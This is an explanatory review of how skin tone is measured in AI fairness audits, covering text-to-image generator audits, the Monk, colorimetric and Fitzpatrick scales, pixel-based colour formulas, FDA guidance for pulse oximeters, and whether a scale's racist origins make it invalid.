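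Viewers can still allow for lighting, as they do when they recognise a tablecloth painted in blue shadow as white. Lu (2025), in *TrueSkin*, collected judgements of this kind for 7,299 images, 5,509 of them generated. Six annotators chose among six tones from "pale" to "dark", and Lu kept the images on which at least four agreed. Lu calls the result "true" skin tone. Annotators could all be wrong about the skin tone of a person in a photograph, but a generated image shows no real person, so its "true" tone can only be the one viewers agree on.

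Lu first tried labelling with Monk's ten tones and von Luschan's 36, but the annotators reached a consensus on fewer than 30% of the images. Von Luschan's scale has rarely been tried on pictures, and this result supports the expectation that so many shades would reduce agreement.

When the harm is stereotyping, viewers' perception is the right thing to measure, because the harm depends on what they see. If raters see a face as darker because of its features, that is an error in an audit of real people, but in an audit of generated images it is part of what the picture conveys. However, raters may not see what the audience sees, as two researchers in Virginia might judge a face differently from schoolchildren in Manila.

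How viewers perceive a person's skin colour matters less for other uses. A medical student learning what psoriasis looks like on dark skin needs a picture with realistic colours, even if viewers would recognise the patient as dark-skinned without them.

### From a prompt to a percentage

The auditor writes a prompt that does not mention skin colour, such as "a person" or "a doctor", and runs it many times, because the same prompt produces a different picture each time. If the generator gives 30% of doctors dark skin, the share in a sample of 50 pictures will usually be within about 13 percentage points of 30%, and the share in a sample of 400 within about 5.

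Next, people or an AI model label each picture, or software measures the skin colour from its pixels. The software finds the face, masks out features such as the eyes and lips, and reduces the remaining pixels to one representative colour. It picks the nearest colour on a scale, or computes the individual typology angle (ITA) and converts that to a class. Finally, the auditor compares each group's share of the images with a benchmark. Wan and colleagues found no standard set of prompts or common measure of bias, so results from different audits are hard to compare.

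Small changes to a prompt can change the result. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 usually depicted groups of people with a mix of skin tones, and showed more diversity in groups than in pictures of one person. An auditor who requested only pictures of one person would miss this difference.

### Lighting and style

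Pixel colour depends on the style of a picture as well as on the skin it depicts. In one portrait in Lu's collection, strong red light makes most of a woman's skin look red, but a small patch in the middle of her face suggests that she is pale. Software that computed ITA from the pixels matched the annotators' labels for 24.84% of images, slightly more than the 23% it would have matched by calling every image "dark", the most common label in the collection.

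Lighting that varies with the prompt can also create a false difference between groups. *GLEaN* (2026) used a masked area of the face to assign a Monk tone to each prompt word: 5 for "doctor", 6 for "judge" and 9 for "convict". If a generator tends to put doctors in bright clinics and convicts in dim cells, some of this difference could come from the lighting. An auditor could check this by having people label the same pictures, since human labellers partly allow for exposure.

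### Bloomberg's audit of Stable Diffusion

Auditors studied generated faces before text prompts became common. *Imagining an Engineer* (2018) describes a generator trained on photographs of engineering researchers. People who labelled its output found that it favoured lighter skin, and the study concluded that the generator had exaggerated the bias in its training photographs.

The best-known early audit of a text-to-image system is Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023). Reporters had Stable Diffusion make 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs and three words related to crime, 5,100 in all. They averaged the colour of the facial skin in each picture and used the average to assign the picture one of the six Fitzpatrick types, which they split into lighter and darker groups as Gender Shades had. Fitzpatrick's scale has no official colours, so the results depended partly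 on the colours the reporters chose for each type.

Lighter skin dominated the pictures for every high-paying job. Darker skin appeared in 70% of pictures of fast-food workers, 68% of social workers and more than 80% of inmates. Bloomberg compared these shares with US statistics, in which 70% of fast-food workers and 65% of social workers are white, and people of colour make up less than half of the prison population. It acknowledged that it was comparing skin tone with race, which are not the same.

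### Why census data do not give skin tones

To turn racial statistics into a skin-tone benchmark, an auditor needs to know how skin tone varies within each racial group:

darker share of population = sum over groups of (group's share × darker share within group)

Suppose 70% of a workforce is white. If 5% of the white workers and 60% of the others have darker skin, then 21.5% of the whole workforce does. If the figures are 25% and 90%, the share is 44.5%. The census would record the same racial mix in both cases.

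Racial data can still put an upper limit on the plausible share of fast-food workers with darker skin. Workers who aren't white make up only 30% of the workforce, but 70% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of fast-food workers showed darker skin. Even if all of those workers had darker skin, 57% of white workers would also need it for the pictures to match the workforce. That is implausible, even though "white" covers a wide range of tones because US statistics treat Hispanic origin as separate from race. Bloomberg's conclusion about fast-food workers therefore holds despite the mismatch between race and skin tone, unless dim or warm lighting caused many light-skinned faces to be classified as darker types.

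Its conclusion that the model was "not too far off" for CEOs and lawyers is weaker. More than 80% of people in those jobs are white, and more than 80% of the pictures showed lighter skin. But some people in those jobs who are not white also have lighter skin, so the real share with lighter skin could be well above the share who are white.

A survey that directly records skin tone avoids the conversion. *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery* (O'Malley, Veenhuizen and Ahmed, 2024) used a 2012 US election survey that had placed 1,994 people on a ten-tone scale. Three researchers rated AI-generated pictures of psoriasis on the same scale. The three lightest tones covered 60% of the people surveyed, 96% of DALL-E 3's pictures and all of Midjourney's.

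The researchers then added instructions that made DALL-E 3 choose skin tones according to the survey's distribution. They reported no significant difference from the US population, using a strict significance threshold and a test that compared all ten tones at once. But 78% of the 100 new pictures were still in the three lightest tones, compared with 60% in the survey, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The survey is also an imperfect benchmark because it is old and may under-represent groups who vote less.

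### Two commercial generators in early 2026

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each generator ran each prompt 400 times, for a total of 3,200 pictures. A face-analysis program estimated each person's gender and race. Other software corrected the colours, measured the skin colour and matched it to three scales, including Fitzpatrick's. The Fitzpatrick figures below are averages over the four prompts.

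| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Labelled as white | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Labelled as Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Fitzpatrick types I–II | 55% | 92% |
| Fitzpatrick type III | 30% | 8% |
| Fitzpatrick types IV–VI | 15% | under 1% |

The two generators look almost equally skewed by race, but GPT Image looks much more skewed by skin tone. The two kinds of label also conflict on individual pictures. The program labelled 38 of GPT Image's faces as Black, but only four of GPT Image's pictures fell in types IV to VI, so at least 34 of those faces must have received types I to III. The program also labelled at least 180 of Gemini's faces as white although they received types IV to VI.

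Some of these could be light-skinned Black people and tanned white people, but the software may also have made mistakes. To correct the colours, it treated the brightest part of the background as white. If the background contained only mid-grey, this would brighten the whole picture, including the skin.

Balestri suggests that make-up explains part of the difference in skin tone, because both generators often gave women blush and warm-toned cosmetics, which can make skin measure darker. GPT Image's results offer little support for this explanation. Women made up 0.8% of its pictures for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone", yet the average Monk tone was slightly lighter for "someone" (3.42 against 3.50).

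The findings apply to the versions available in late January 2026. By October, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) was auditing GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro. Newer versions do not necessarily produce more diverse images. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), the share of people who appeared white in pictures of various occupations rose from 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

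### Jobs, places and surnames

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used prompts that suggest race without naming it. They chose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames for which US census data give a racial breakdown. They ran each prompt 100 times on each of Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, producing 45,000 pictures. To limit differences in lighting and pose, they asked for plain portraits in the style of an ID photo.

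An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the faces into white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other. Two of the researchers labelled 300 of the same pictures. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with Gemini. Agreement on who looked Hispanic was only 0.463. Separate software measured skin colour from the pixels without assigning it to a scale.

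For each prompt, the researchers measured how far the racial mix in the pictures was from the census:

distance = ½ × sum over groups of |share in pictures − share in census|

A distance of 0.2 means that a fifth of the pictures would have to change group to match the census. The average distance was 0.31 for both Flux and Imagen and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. All three generators under-represented Black people. Imagen did so the most, with only 172 pictures labelled as Black, and it fell short of the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%.

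Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones. Faces labelled as Black were also much darker in its images, with an average lightness (L*) of 31.5, compared with 48.0 in Flux's and 50.1 in Imagen's. An audit that counted only races would miss this difference, which is relevant to colourism. The researchers acknowledge that lighting may account for some of it.

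### What the shares should match

The choice of benchmark can decide whether a generator counts as biased. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, so a generator that made 5% of its lawyers Black would match the workforce, but equal shares among four racial groups would require 25%. Mucher and colleagues ask whether generators should reflect the profession as it is or as it might become, and leave the decision to the schools and companies that use them.

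A workforce benchmark tests whether a generator exaggerates existing inequality, but a generator that copies that inequality faithfully will pass. The result also depends on which workforce the auditor chooses. Bloomberg defended its use of US figures by arguing that US material dominates the internet, where the training pictures came from. That is a reason to expect American results, but a user in Lagos might still want pictures of Nigerian doctors. Comparing a generator's output with its training pictures, as Thong and colleagues did, would show whether the generator had increased the bias, but not whether the training pictures fairly represented any population.

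*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) includes an equal share for each of the six Fitzpatrick types as one possible target for generated images. Equal shares avoid copying past discrimination, but the result depends on how the scale divides skin tones. A third of the people would be type V or VI only because those are two of the six classes. On a scale with more classes for dark skin, equal shares would produce more dark-skinned people.

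Equal shares also make no sense for some prompts. A picture of a particular historical group should look like that group. Wan and colleagues point to Google's Gemini, whose attempts at diversity produced inaccurate and offensive pictures.

Nizam and Davis propose that auditors state their target openly and report how far the generated images differ from it. Readers can then disagree with the target without rejecting the counts. Nizam and Davis also separate race from skin tone. Their system can use racial statistics to write prompts such as "a doctor who is Asian", but they don't claim that matching a racial target will produce any particular distribution of skin tones.

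### Whether to label race

Labelling skin tone alone misses much of what viewers notice. When Bloomberg asked for a "terrorist", Stable Diffusion consistently produced men with dark facial hair, often with head coverings. An image of a lighter-skinned man with these features would count as "lighter" while still repeating a stereotype about Muslims. Mucher and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion over-represented Asian people as CEOs and under-represented them as nail technicians. Skin-tone labels would be poor at detecting this because East Asian and white skin tones overlap so much. Race labels also allow a direct comparison with census data.

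The objection to race labels is that no one can check them. Nizam and Davis avoid them partly because appearance is an unreliable guide to race. Disagreements between raters support this concern. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, raters disagreed about ethnicity in 14.7% of 1,200 pictures, but about gender in only one picture. In *Beyond the stereotypes*, a study of generated anaesthesiologists, chance-corrected agreement on race ranged from 0.13 to 0.87, depending on the generator and the role.

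Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, had two anaesthesiologists label 4,400 pictures of hospital staff. The raters judged about 71% of the people to have light skin and 68% to be "Caucasian". Because the same raters made both judgements, one may have influenced the other, so the two labels may not be independent measurements.

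Luccioni and colleagues avoided labelling individual faces by race. They generated pictures from 68 prompts that named an ethnicity, a gender or both, and used software to sort the pictures into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then checked which clusters the pictures for 146 professions most resembled. However, the clusters come from the generators' own pictures of each group. If a generator's pictures of Black women all look much alike, a picture of a Black woman who looks different may end up in another cluster.

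The objection is strongest when a race label is meant to state a fact about the person depicted, and weaker when it records how viewers see that person. If six of ten viewers see a generated woman as Hispanic and four see her as white, no further evidence could show which group is right. The auditor can report that split alongside her apparent skin tone instead of assigning her to one category.

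## Replacement measures: Monk's scale, colorimetric scales and colour formulas

Auditors who stop using Fitzpatrick's types still need a way to record skin tone in photographs and generated images. The alternatives are newer colour charts, formulas applied to pixels, and instruments held against the skin.

### Monk's ten tones

Monk studies colourism, the unequal treatment of people by how light or dark their skin is. In his talk for the FDA, he reports that schooling among Americans aged 25 to 44 differed by 10.2 months between Black and white people. The gap was 15.4 months between light- and dark-skinned people in the National Survey of American Life, most of whose participants are Black. A researcher who recorded only race would miss this larger gap. Monk wanted a cheap, reliable way to record skin tone, with a wider range of tones than earlier charts and "an optimal number of choices".

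There is some evidence that ten choices are enough. In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* (2024), Monk, Eyee, Courtney Heldreth and others surveyed 2,214 people in the United States to compare Fitzpatrick's six types, Monk's ten tones and a 40-shade palette from Rihanna's make-up brand, Fenty Beauty. Respondents, especially women, people of colour and those with darker skin, found Fitzpatrick's scale less inclusive than the other two. Monk's tones and the Fenty palette did about equally well, so the 30 extra shades did little to make people feel better represented.

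The survey addresses how a scale affects the people it classifies, which is one part of validity. It doesn't show that the colours match anyone's skin. Monk also helped test his own scale.

Cook and colleagues complain that the method behind the ten colours "is not publicly known". Monk says he drew on fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, software that generates faces for psychology experiments, and world maps of ultraviolet exposure and skin colour. But his account of these sources leaves out how many people were measured and how the material was turned into ten colours, so nobody else can repeat the work. He also tested the scale in interviews and national surveys, and a long-running US study of ageing adopted it in 2021, a year before Google released it to the public.

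### Uneven steps

Google publishes exact values for the ten tones of Monk's scale. Cheng (2024) analysed them for the FDA in *Monastic Color Reproduction* and found that the steps between tones vary widely.

| Monk tone | Lightness (L*) | Delta E to the next tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 92.3 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 93.1 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 77.9 | 23.4 |
| 6 | 55.1 | 14.8 |
| 7 | 42.5 | 13.8 |
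| 8 | 30.7 | 15.1 |
| 9 | 21.1 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 14.6 | – |

On Monk's scale, tone 3 is slightly lighter than tone 2, so a rater has to tell them apart by yellowness. Tone 1 is almost as light as the white tiles that technicians use to calibrate colorimeters, and tone 10 is darker than the black-out tape in optics laboratories.

Cook and colleagues measured skin lightness of about L* 30 to 70 in volunteers, and only tones 6, 7 and 8 fall within that range. The average white participant in Lu and colleagues' measurements is closer in lightness to tone 6 than to tone 5, yet Cook's raters gave every picture of a white person an average rating below 5. People evidently treat the chart more as a ranking from lightest to darkest than as a set of colours to match.

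A ranking is enough for an audit that compares lighter with darker faces. But combining human labels with labels from software that picks the nearest colour causes problems, because the two methods can give the same person quite different tones.

Cheng also plotted the tones against 3,840 instrument readings and found a poor fit. Those readings came from white, Chinese, Kurdish and Thai people, so they are little help in judging the dark end of the scale.

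Google offers annotators each tone as an "orb", a shaded ball that includes lighter and darker versions of the colour. Wueller, Parulski and Hofmann-Sievert, in *ISO TC42 process for the selection of representative skin tones*, consider this a helpful reminder that real skin is never one uniform colour. Cheng, however, found that the orb for tone 1 contained 1,075 different colours, some of them closest to tones as dark as 6. Cheng suggests this might confuse raters, but did not test it with any.

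### Printing the chart

Doctors and survey interviewers need the Monk scale on paper, but Google defines it only as numeric colour values. Cheng tried four combinations of printer and paper. Each printed patch had to be closer in colour to its intended tone than to any of the other nine, because otherwise someone holding the card against a patient's arm could record the wrong tone.

A consumer inkjet printer with glossy paper passed easily. The same printer with matte paper failed because tone 10 came out closer to tone 9 than to its own target. An office laser printer that cost more than $3,000, tested with plain paper and Google's uncorrected values, did worst. It printed tones 3 and 4 closer to tone 2, and tone 10 closer to tone 9. A small photo printer passed with larger errors than the inkjet.

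Making the good chart required a spectrophotometer and more than a thousand test patches. Cheng also recommends remeasuring each chart periodically, because inks and paper age, as they did in Broca's nineteenth-century charts.

People who label photographs usually see the scale on a screen. This avoids differences in printing, but screens also vary in how they show colour. Cook and colleagues did not calibrate their tablets, and they note that most studies of this kind don't, since the raters often work remotely.

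### A scale built from instrument readings

Cook and colleagues built their Colorimetric Skin Tone scale from 2,517 colorimeter readings of faces, which their laboratory had collected in earlier studies. They first chose ten lightness values, evenly spaced from L* 70 down to L* 20, or about 5.6 units apart. They then used the readings to fit two curves that predict the rest of the colour from its lightness:

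hue = *a*₀ + *a*₁L* + *a*₂L*²

chroma = *c*₀ + *c*₁L* + *c*₂L*²

Hue is where the colour lies between red and yellow, and chroma is how strong the colour is. Putting each of the ten lightness values into the two formulas gives the ten colours. Each tone is therefore roughly the typical colour of people in that sample with that lightness.

The scale's main advantage over Monk's is that anyone with the readings could repeat the calculation. More of its tones also fall within the lightness range common in human skin. Eight of its ten tones have an L* between 30 and 70, compared with three of Monk's. When volunteers picked their own tone, their choice was generally closer to their measured skin colour than when they used Monk's scale, and the improvement was greatest for lighter skin.

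The two darkest tones, at about L* 26 and L* 20, rest on weaker evidence. The lowest L* among the laboratory's later volunteers was only about 30. If the earlier readings covered a similar range, these two colours come from extending the curves past the data.

Cook and colleagues say the readings came from "diverse volunteers", but give no breakdown by race or region. The same laboratory's 2021 study analysed only Black and white volunteers at a single site. The hue and chroma of the scale's tones depend on who took part, although the even steps of lightness do not. If most of the readings near L* 45 came from Black Americans, the tone at that lightness has their typical hue, and an equally dark Indian person with redder skin may have no good match on the scale.

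Volunteers also said which scale matched their skin better, and their answers depended on the background colour. On grey, every racial group preferred the colorimetric scale, Black volunteers most strongly. On white, Asian, Hispanic and white volunteers preferred Monk's, while Black volunteers still preferred the colorimetric one. These results complicate the earlier survey, which found Monk's scale more inclusive than Fitzpatrick's but did not include a scale built from instrument readings.

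Better colours did not stop raters from judging white people lighter than equally light Black people.

### The typology angle from photographs

Software can compute the individual typology angle (ITA) from an image's pixels, without human raters. This works best under controlled lighting. In *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, Ulrich, Zink and colleagues (2025) used whole-body scans of 214 patients in a standard pose at a Munich skin clinic. Their program found the face and forearms, averaged the ITA over the skin and converted it to a Monk tone. It was right for 89% of faces and 92% of arms.

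But most of the patients had intermediate tones, which made a high score easier to get. When the researchers gave each tone equal weight, accuracy fell to 68% for faces and 66% for arms. Converting the same angles to Fitzpatrick types was much less accurate, at 20% for faces and less than 1% for arms.

Skin type is harder to estimate from ordinary photographs. In *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026) cut 920 patches of healthy skin from pictures of skin lesions that dermatologists had labelled with Fitzpatrick types. They converted each patch's individual typology angle (ITA) to a Fitzpatrick type using the usual class boundaries. The result matched the dermatologist's label for 22.9% of patches, whereas labelling every patch type II would have matched 51.3%.

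Part of this failure comes from the labels. People of types I to IV overlap in skin colour even when researchers measure it with an instrument, so no colour formula could have separated them well. The test also provides almost no evidence about very dark skin, because all three type VI patches came from the collection's only photograph of type VI skin.

Individual cases are better evidence against the angle because they show how large the lighting errors can be. A patch of type I skin in shadow had an angle of −7 degrees, which counts as brown, and a patch of type V skin in bright light had an angle of 59 degrees, which counts as very light.

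The formula magnifies such errors most for medium-brown skin, where an auditor is likely to draw the line between "lighter" and "darker". Thong and colleagues digitally changed the lighting on a face and found that L* moved by up to 6 units. Suppose a person's yellowness (b*) is 18. If brighter light raises L* from 65 to 71, the angle goes from 40 to 49 degrees. If it raises L* from 50 to 56, the angle goes from 0 to 18 degrees, twice as far. Alipour and colleagues believe that lighting distorts the angle most for the darkest skin. Shadows may well cause larger errors there, although the same change in L* moves the angle less than it does for medium-brown skin.

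The angle also leaves out redness (a*). Two people with L* 60 and b* 16 both have an angle of 32 degrees, even if one has an a* of 8 and the other an a* of 16. Their colours would differ by a Delta E of 8, which is easily visible. Chardon and colleagues, who introduced the angle in 1991, acknowledged that redness would be needed to describe populations other than the white volunteers they had measured.

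Redness still affects the angle, even though the formula leaves it out. Extra blood near the surface also darkens skin, so flushed skin gets a lower angle. Ulrich and colleagues excluded patients with widespread redness for this reason.

### Redder and yellower skin

Thong and colleagues add a second number to lightness, the hue angle:

hue angle = arctan(b* / a*) × 180/π

For skin, the hue angle runs from 0 degrees (red) to 90 degrees (yellow). The two people with the same typology angle have hue angles of 63 and 45 degrees, so the study's 55-degree cutoff classes the first as yellower and the second as redder. The researchers pair the hue angle with L* instead of the typology angle because both angles are calculated from b* and would partly repeat the same information.

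Their argument for using two numbers starts from studio portraits whose subjects had stated their ethnicity. Lightness alone separated Black from white people fairly well. Asian people were mostly on the yellower side, while white and Latino people of similar lightness varied more in hue. A developer who checked diversity only by lightness could cover the whole range with Black and white faces and not notice that other groups were missing.

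Two widely used face collections have this kind of gap. The table shows the share of photographs in each group, counting an L* above 60 as light.

| | CelebAMask-HQ (30,000 photographs) | FFHQ (70,000 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Light and redder | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Light and yellower | 27.5% | 13.4% |
| Dark and redder | 19.3% | 29.1% |
| Dark and yellower | 6.3% | 4.7% |

Only about one in seven of FFHQ's dark faces is on the yellower side.

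Thong and colleagues also tested Twitter's image-cropping program, which decided which part of a picture to show in a preview. They gave it 22,500 pairs made from 739 studio portraits and recorded which face it kept. They estimated that it would choose a lighter face over a darker one 61% of the time, and a redder face over a yellower one 58% of the time. It favoured light, redder faces most and dark, yellower faces least. The photographers had controlled the lighting, so bad exposure is an unlikely explanation.

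The researchers tested programs that detect smiles on faces from CelebAMask-HQ, using edits meant to change only the skin colour. Making the skin redder cut Microsoft's accuracy on unsmiling faces from 80.8% to 69.8%, because the program classified more of them as smiling. An audit by lightness would have missed this effect of redness. Lightness mattered more for gender. With lighter skin, Amazon's accuracy on men fell from 94.8% to 90.7%, while its accuracy on women barely changed. Muthukumar and colleagues had found that such edits left classifiers' answers largely the same, so the size of this effect may depend on the program or the editing method. The editing software also altered some backgrounds and the direction of people's gaze. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared the edited pictures with versions put through the same software without a colour change.

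Their face recognition results are less convincing. Three programs did slightly better on redder than on yellower faces, but the differences were about one percentage point or less in a test of 1,000 pairs, so they could easily be due to chance. One program did best on dark, yellower faces.

Hue stayed stable when the researchers changed the direction and strength of the light. They did not test coloured light, and a warm bulb or blusher can change the hue of a face considerably. Splitting people by both lightness and hue also produces four groups instead of two, so an auditor needs more photographs to get reliable error rates for each.

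### Measuring volunteers

Instruments avoid most of these problems, but only for people who agree to be measured in person. In Cook and colleagues' study, a researcher met each volunteer to answer questions and obtain consent. Staff then took readings from both hands and both sides of the face, and wiped the device with alcohol before the next person. Eight of the 1,857 volunteers declined to have their skin measured. The general public might refuse more often, since these volunteers had already come to a test of biometric equipment. People who agree to a reading may also object to having their photographs published, as did one of the eight people whose faces the raters judged.

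Measuring people in person produces smaller datasets than labelling images from the web. Cook's team measured fewer than 2,000 people over two events, whereas Schumann's raters labelled 86,809 faces in existing photographs. An auditor interested in apparent skin tone would also still need labels made from the images.

An auditor can measure the skin colour of a sample instead of everyone. For example, if a company has photographs of 10,000 customers, the auditor could measure 300 of those customers and compare the readings with the raters' labels to see how often the labels are wrong and whether the mistakes depend on race. If the 300 are typical of the rest, the auditor could then estimate how much the mistakes had shrunk or enlarged the measured performance gap among all 10,000.

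### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The FDA has drafted rules of this kind for pulse oximeters, the blood-oxygen devices in Martin and colleagues' study. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's 2013 guidance recommended studies of at least 10 people, including at least two with darkly pigmented skin. Monk objected in his talk that nobody had defined "darkly pigmented", so a company could meet the recommendation with two people of medium-brown skin.

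A January 2025 FDA draft raises the number of participants to 150 or more. Companies would sort them into three groups by Monk tone, with at least a quarter in each. The FDA also wants the typology angle measured, as an objective check on a subjective scale. A chart lets staff recruit a suitable mix of people quickly, while an instrument reading shows how dark the skin is where the sensor sits. The reading matters because Monk groups overlap in measured colour, as Diamantidis and colleagues found in Rotterdam.

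A company whose device performs comparably across skin tones could say so on the package, and the FDA would list the device on its website. None of this is binding, and the draft is still not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, meaning the agency will publish the final guidance if resources permit.

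Photographic standards need more improvement. Wueller and colleagues, who belong to a group that advises the photography committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on skin tones, found eight ISO documents with skin-coloured test patches. The four on cameras and image capture typically use two patches, "light skin" and "dark skin", from a 1976 chart. One of the printing documents has six light browns and no dark brown.

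The group reviewed ten sets of skin colours, including Fitzpatrick's and von Luschan's, and at first favoured Monk's. It then rejected Monk's because the three lightest tones are too light for photographic paper and the colours are yellower than real skin and lack the red of blood. These are good reasons not to print Monk's tones on a camera test chart, but they matter less for an audit in which people only have to rank faces from light to dark.

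Instead, the group turned to Pantone's guide of 138 skin colours. Many of these reflect each wavelength of light much as skin does. This matters because cameras respond to light differently from the eye, so two surfaces that look identical to a person can look different in a photograph. Since 138 patches would not fit on a test chart, the group planned to select a few and explain its choice in a technical report, which it was drafting in 2025.

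The International Commission on Illumination, which defined CIELAB, is working on a database of measured skin colours from people of different ethnicities, ages and genders, along with a recommended method for taking the measurements. A scale built from this database could come with a description of whose skin it represents, which Monk's and Cook's scales currently lack.

### Choosing a measure

The table matches each measure to the audits where its weaknesses do least harm.

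| Measure | What it was built from | What it needs | Audits it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk Skin Tone scale | Fieldwork in the US and Brazil, face-generating software and world maps, with no published procedure | Several raters per picture, a fixed background and, on paper, a colour-checked print | Comparisons of light and dark faces in large photograph collections or generated images |
| Colorimetric Skin Tone scale | 2,517 instrument readings of faces, with no published breakdown of the people | Several raters per picture and a grey background | The same comparisons, where differences among medium and dark tones matter |
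| Typology angle from pixels | A formula and class boundaries based mainly on light skin | Controlled light, or a grey reference in the picture | Clinical scans and other standardised photographs |
| Lightness and hue from pixels | Two CIELAB measures, with cutoffs from earlier skin research | Software that finds the skin, light without a colour cast and larger samples | Audits of apparent colour in face collections, image croppers and classifiers |
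| Instrument readings | The skin of the people in the test | Volunteers, consent, trained staff and a calibrated device | Medical device trials, face recognition tests with volunteers and checks on raters' labels |

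## Origins: whether a scale's history makes it invalid

Critics of the older scales often begin with their history. Mucher and colleagues, for example, note that Fitzpatrick developed his types to record reactions to ultraviolet light. The same kind of objection seems even stronger against von Luschan's tiles, which anthropologists used to sort people by race. It has four steps:

1. The scale's makers designed it for another purpose, or on the assumption that races form a natural order.
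2. That purpose or assumption shaped the scale's categories, spacing or wording.
3. What it shaped makes the scale's labels wrong for an audit.
4. An audit that uses the scale is therefore invalid.

### Fitzpatrick's types

Fitzpatrick designed his scale to set doses of light therapy for white patients. There is little sign that he believed in a natural order of races. Thong and colleagues note that his best-known paper treats race and ethnicity as cultural and political constructs. They also report that up to half of dermatologists use his skin types to describe race or ethnicity. Much of the scale's racial meaning therefore comes from its users.

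The scale's original purpose shaped its categories. Lasisi writes in *The constraints of racialization* that the brown and black types were an afterthought, as Fitzpatrick himself admitted. The scale therefore makes Europeans look more varied than everyone else, but instrument readings show that European populations have the narrowest range of skin colour. Many populations that the scale would call simply "brown" or "black" have a wider range. Schumann and colleagues point out that the wording of the added types also implies a close link between race, skin tone and reaction to the sun, although race and skin tone predict a person's type only weakly.

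Some of these faults do not affect the labelling of photographs. People who label portraits do not ask about sunburn, so Fitzpatrick's questions cannot mislead them. But they do use his six classes, too few of which are for darker skin. This matters to an auditor comparing how often a system fails on very dark and medium-brown skin, but much less to one who merges the types into two groups. Other serious faults in the labels, such as the effects of dim lighting and perceived race, do not come from Fitzpatrick's scale.

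Even faulty labels do not always make an audit invalid. If a scale has too few dark classes, an audit can miss a failure that affects only the darkest people, so a finding of no gap is weaker evidence. But having too few dark classes cannot explain the large gaps that Gender Shades found.

### Von Luschan's tiles

Anthropologists used the tiles to sort people by race, whatever von Luschan intended. It is much harder to show that ideas about race shaped the tiles themselves. That would take evidence that they affected which colours von Luschan chose or how he spaced them, and Rossi does not record how he chose them. The uneven spacing could reflect a belief about whose differences mattered, but it could also reflect which colours of glass he could get. An auditor can find the faults that matter for an audit, such as neighbouring colours that look identical, by measuring the tiles, without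 knowing who made them.

The argument is stronger against the groups Carleton Coon made from tile numbers in Morocco, because he explained them by ancestry. An auditor who adopted his explanations would be making claims about descent as well as colour, which recording only the tile numbers avoids.

### What an origin can show

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is true or false merely from how it arose. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Its answers are a poor reason to believe anything, but half of them are right. A belief that came from the toy therefore lacks support but may still be true.

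Racists have also condemned ideas for their origin. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including those of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who lost his post in Berlin in 1933. Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* describes how Reichenbach distinguished between a theory's origin and its justification. He seems to have done so in response to the Nazis.

An auditor who rejected every tool with a racist past would also have to give up much of statistics. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) describes Francis Galton, the eugenicist who proposed the mosaic skin-colour standards, as a major figure in the development of social statistics. Galton also introduced correlation, which researchers now use to check skin-tone labels against instrument readings.

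Epstein (2010), in *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*, poses a dilemma for critics who rely on history. If a practice with a bad past is harmless now, its past is irrelevant. If it is still harmful, a critic can show the harm by examining the practice today, and the past adds nothing. Epstein also warns against treating everything that surrounded a concept as part of it. The Nazis had the concept of a paperweight, but studying Nazism doesn't help us understand what a paperweight is. Similarly, "tile 18" means a match with a particular piece of glass, whatever the scale's users believed about race.

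A scale's history can still serve as evidence, as Epstein accepts, especially when other evidence is scarce. An auditor who knows that the Fitzpatrick scale began with white patients has a reason to test its dark end first. The evidence there is mixed. Fitzpatrick type was a poor guide to skin lightness among the Black women in Sommers's study, but the Fitzpatrick colour chart used in San Francisco went almost as dark as Monk's. Klement allows that an origin counts against a belief if the source is wrong more often than it is right. Nobody has shown this of scales developed on white patients, so their origin is a reason to check them rather than reject them.

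History is also relevant when people use a scale's origin to defend it. Epstein discusses the philosopher Gary Gutting's point that a critic who answers such a defence commits no fallacy. Gender Shades chose Fitzpatrick's types partly for their scientific origins, so critics can fairly reply that the science was about dosing ultraviolet lamps.

Neither a good origin nor a bad one shows whether a scale is valid. Balestri describes Monk's scale as an attempt to separate skin tone from racial types. Yet when Cook and colleagues had people use it to rate photographs, perceived race still affected the ratings.

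### Thirty-six colours from a paint catalogue

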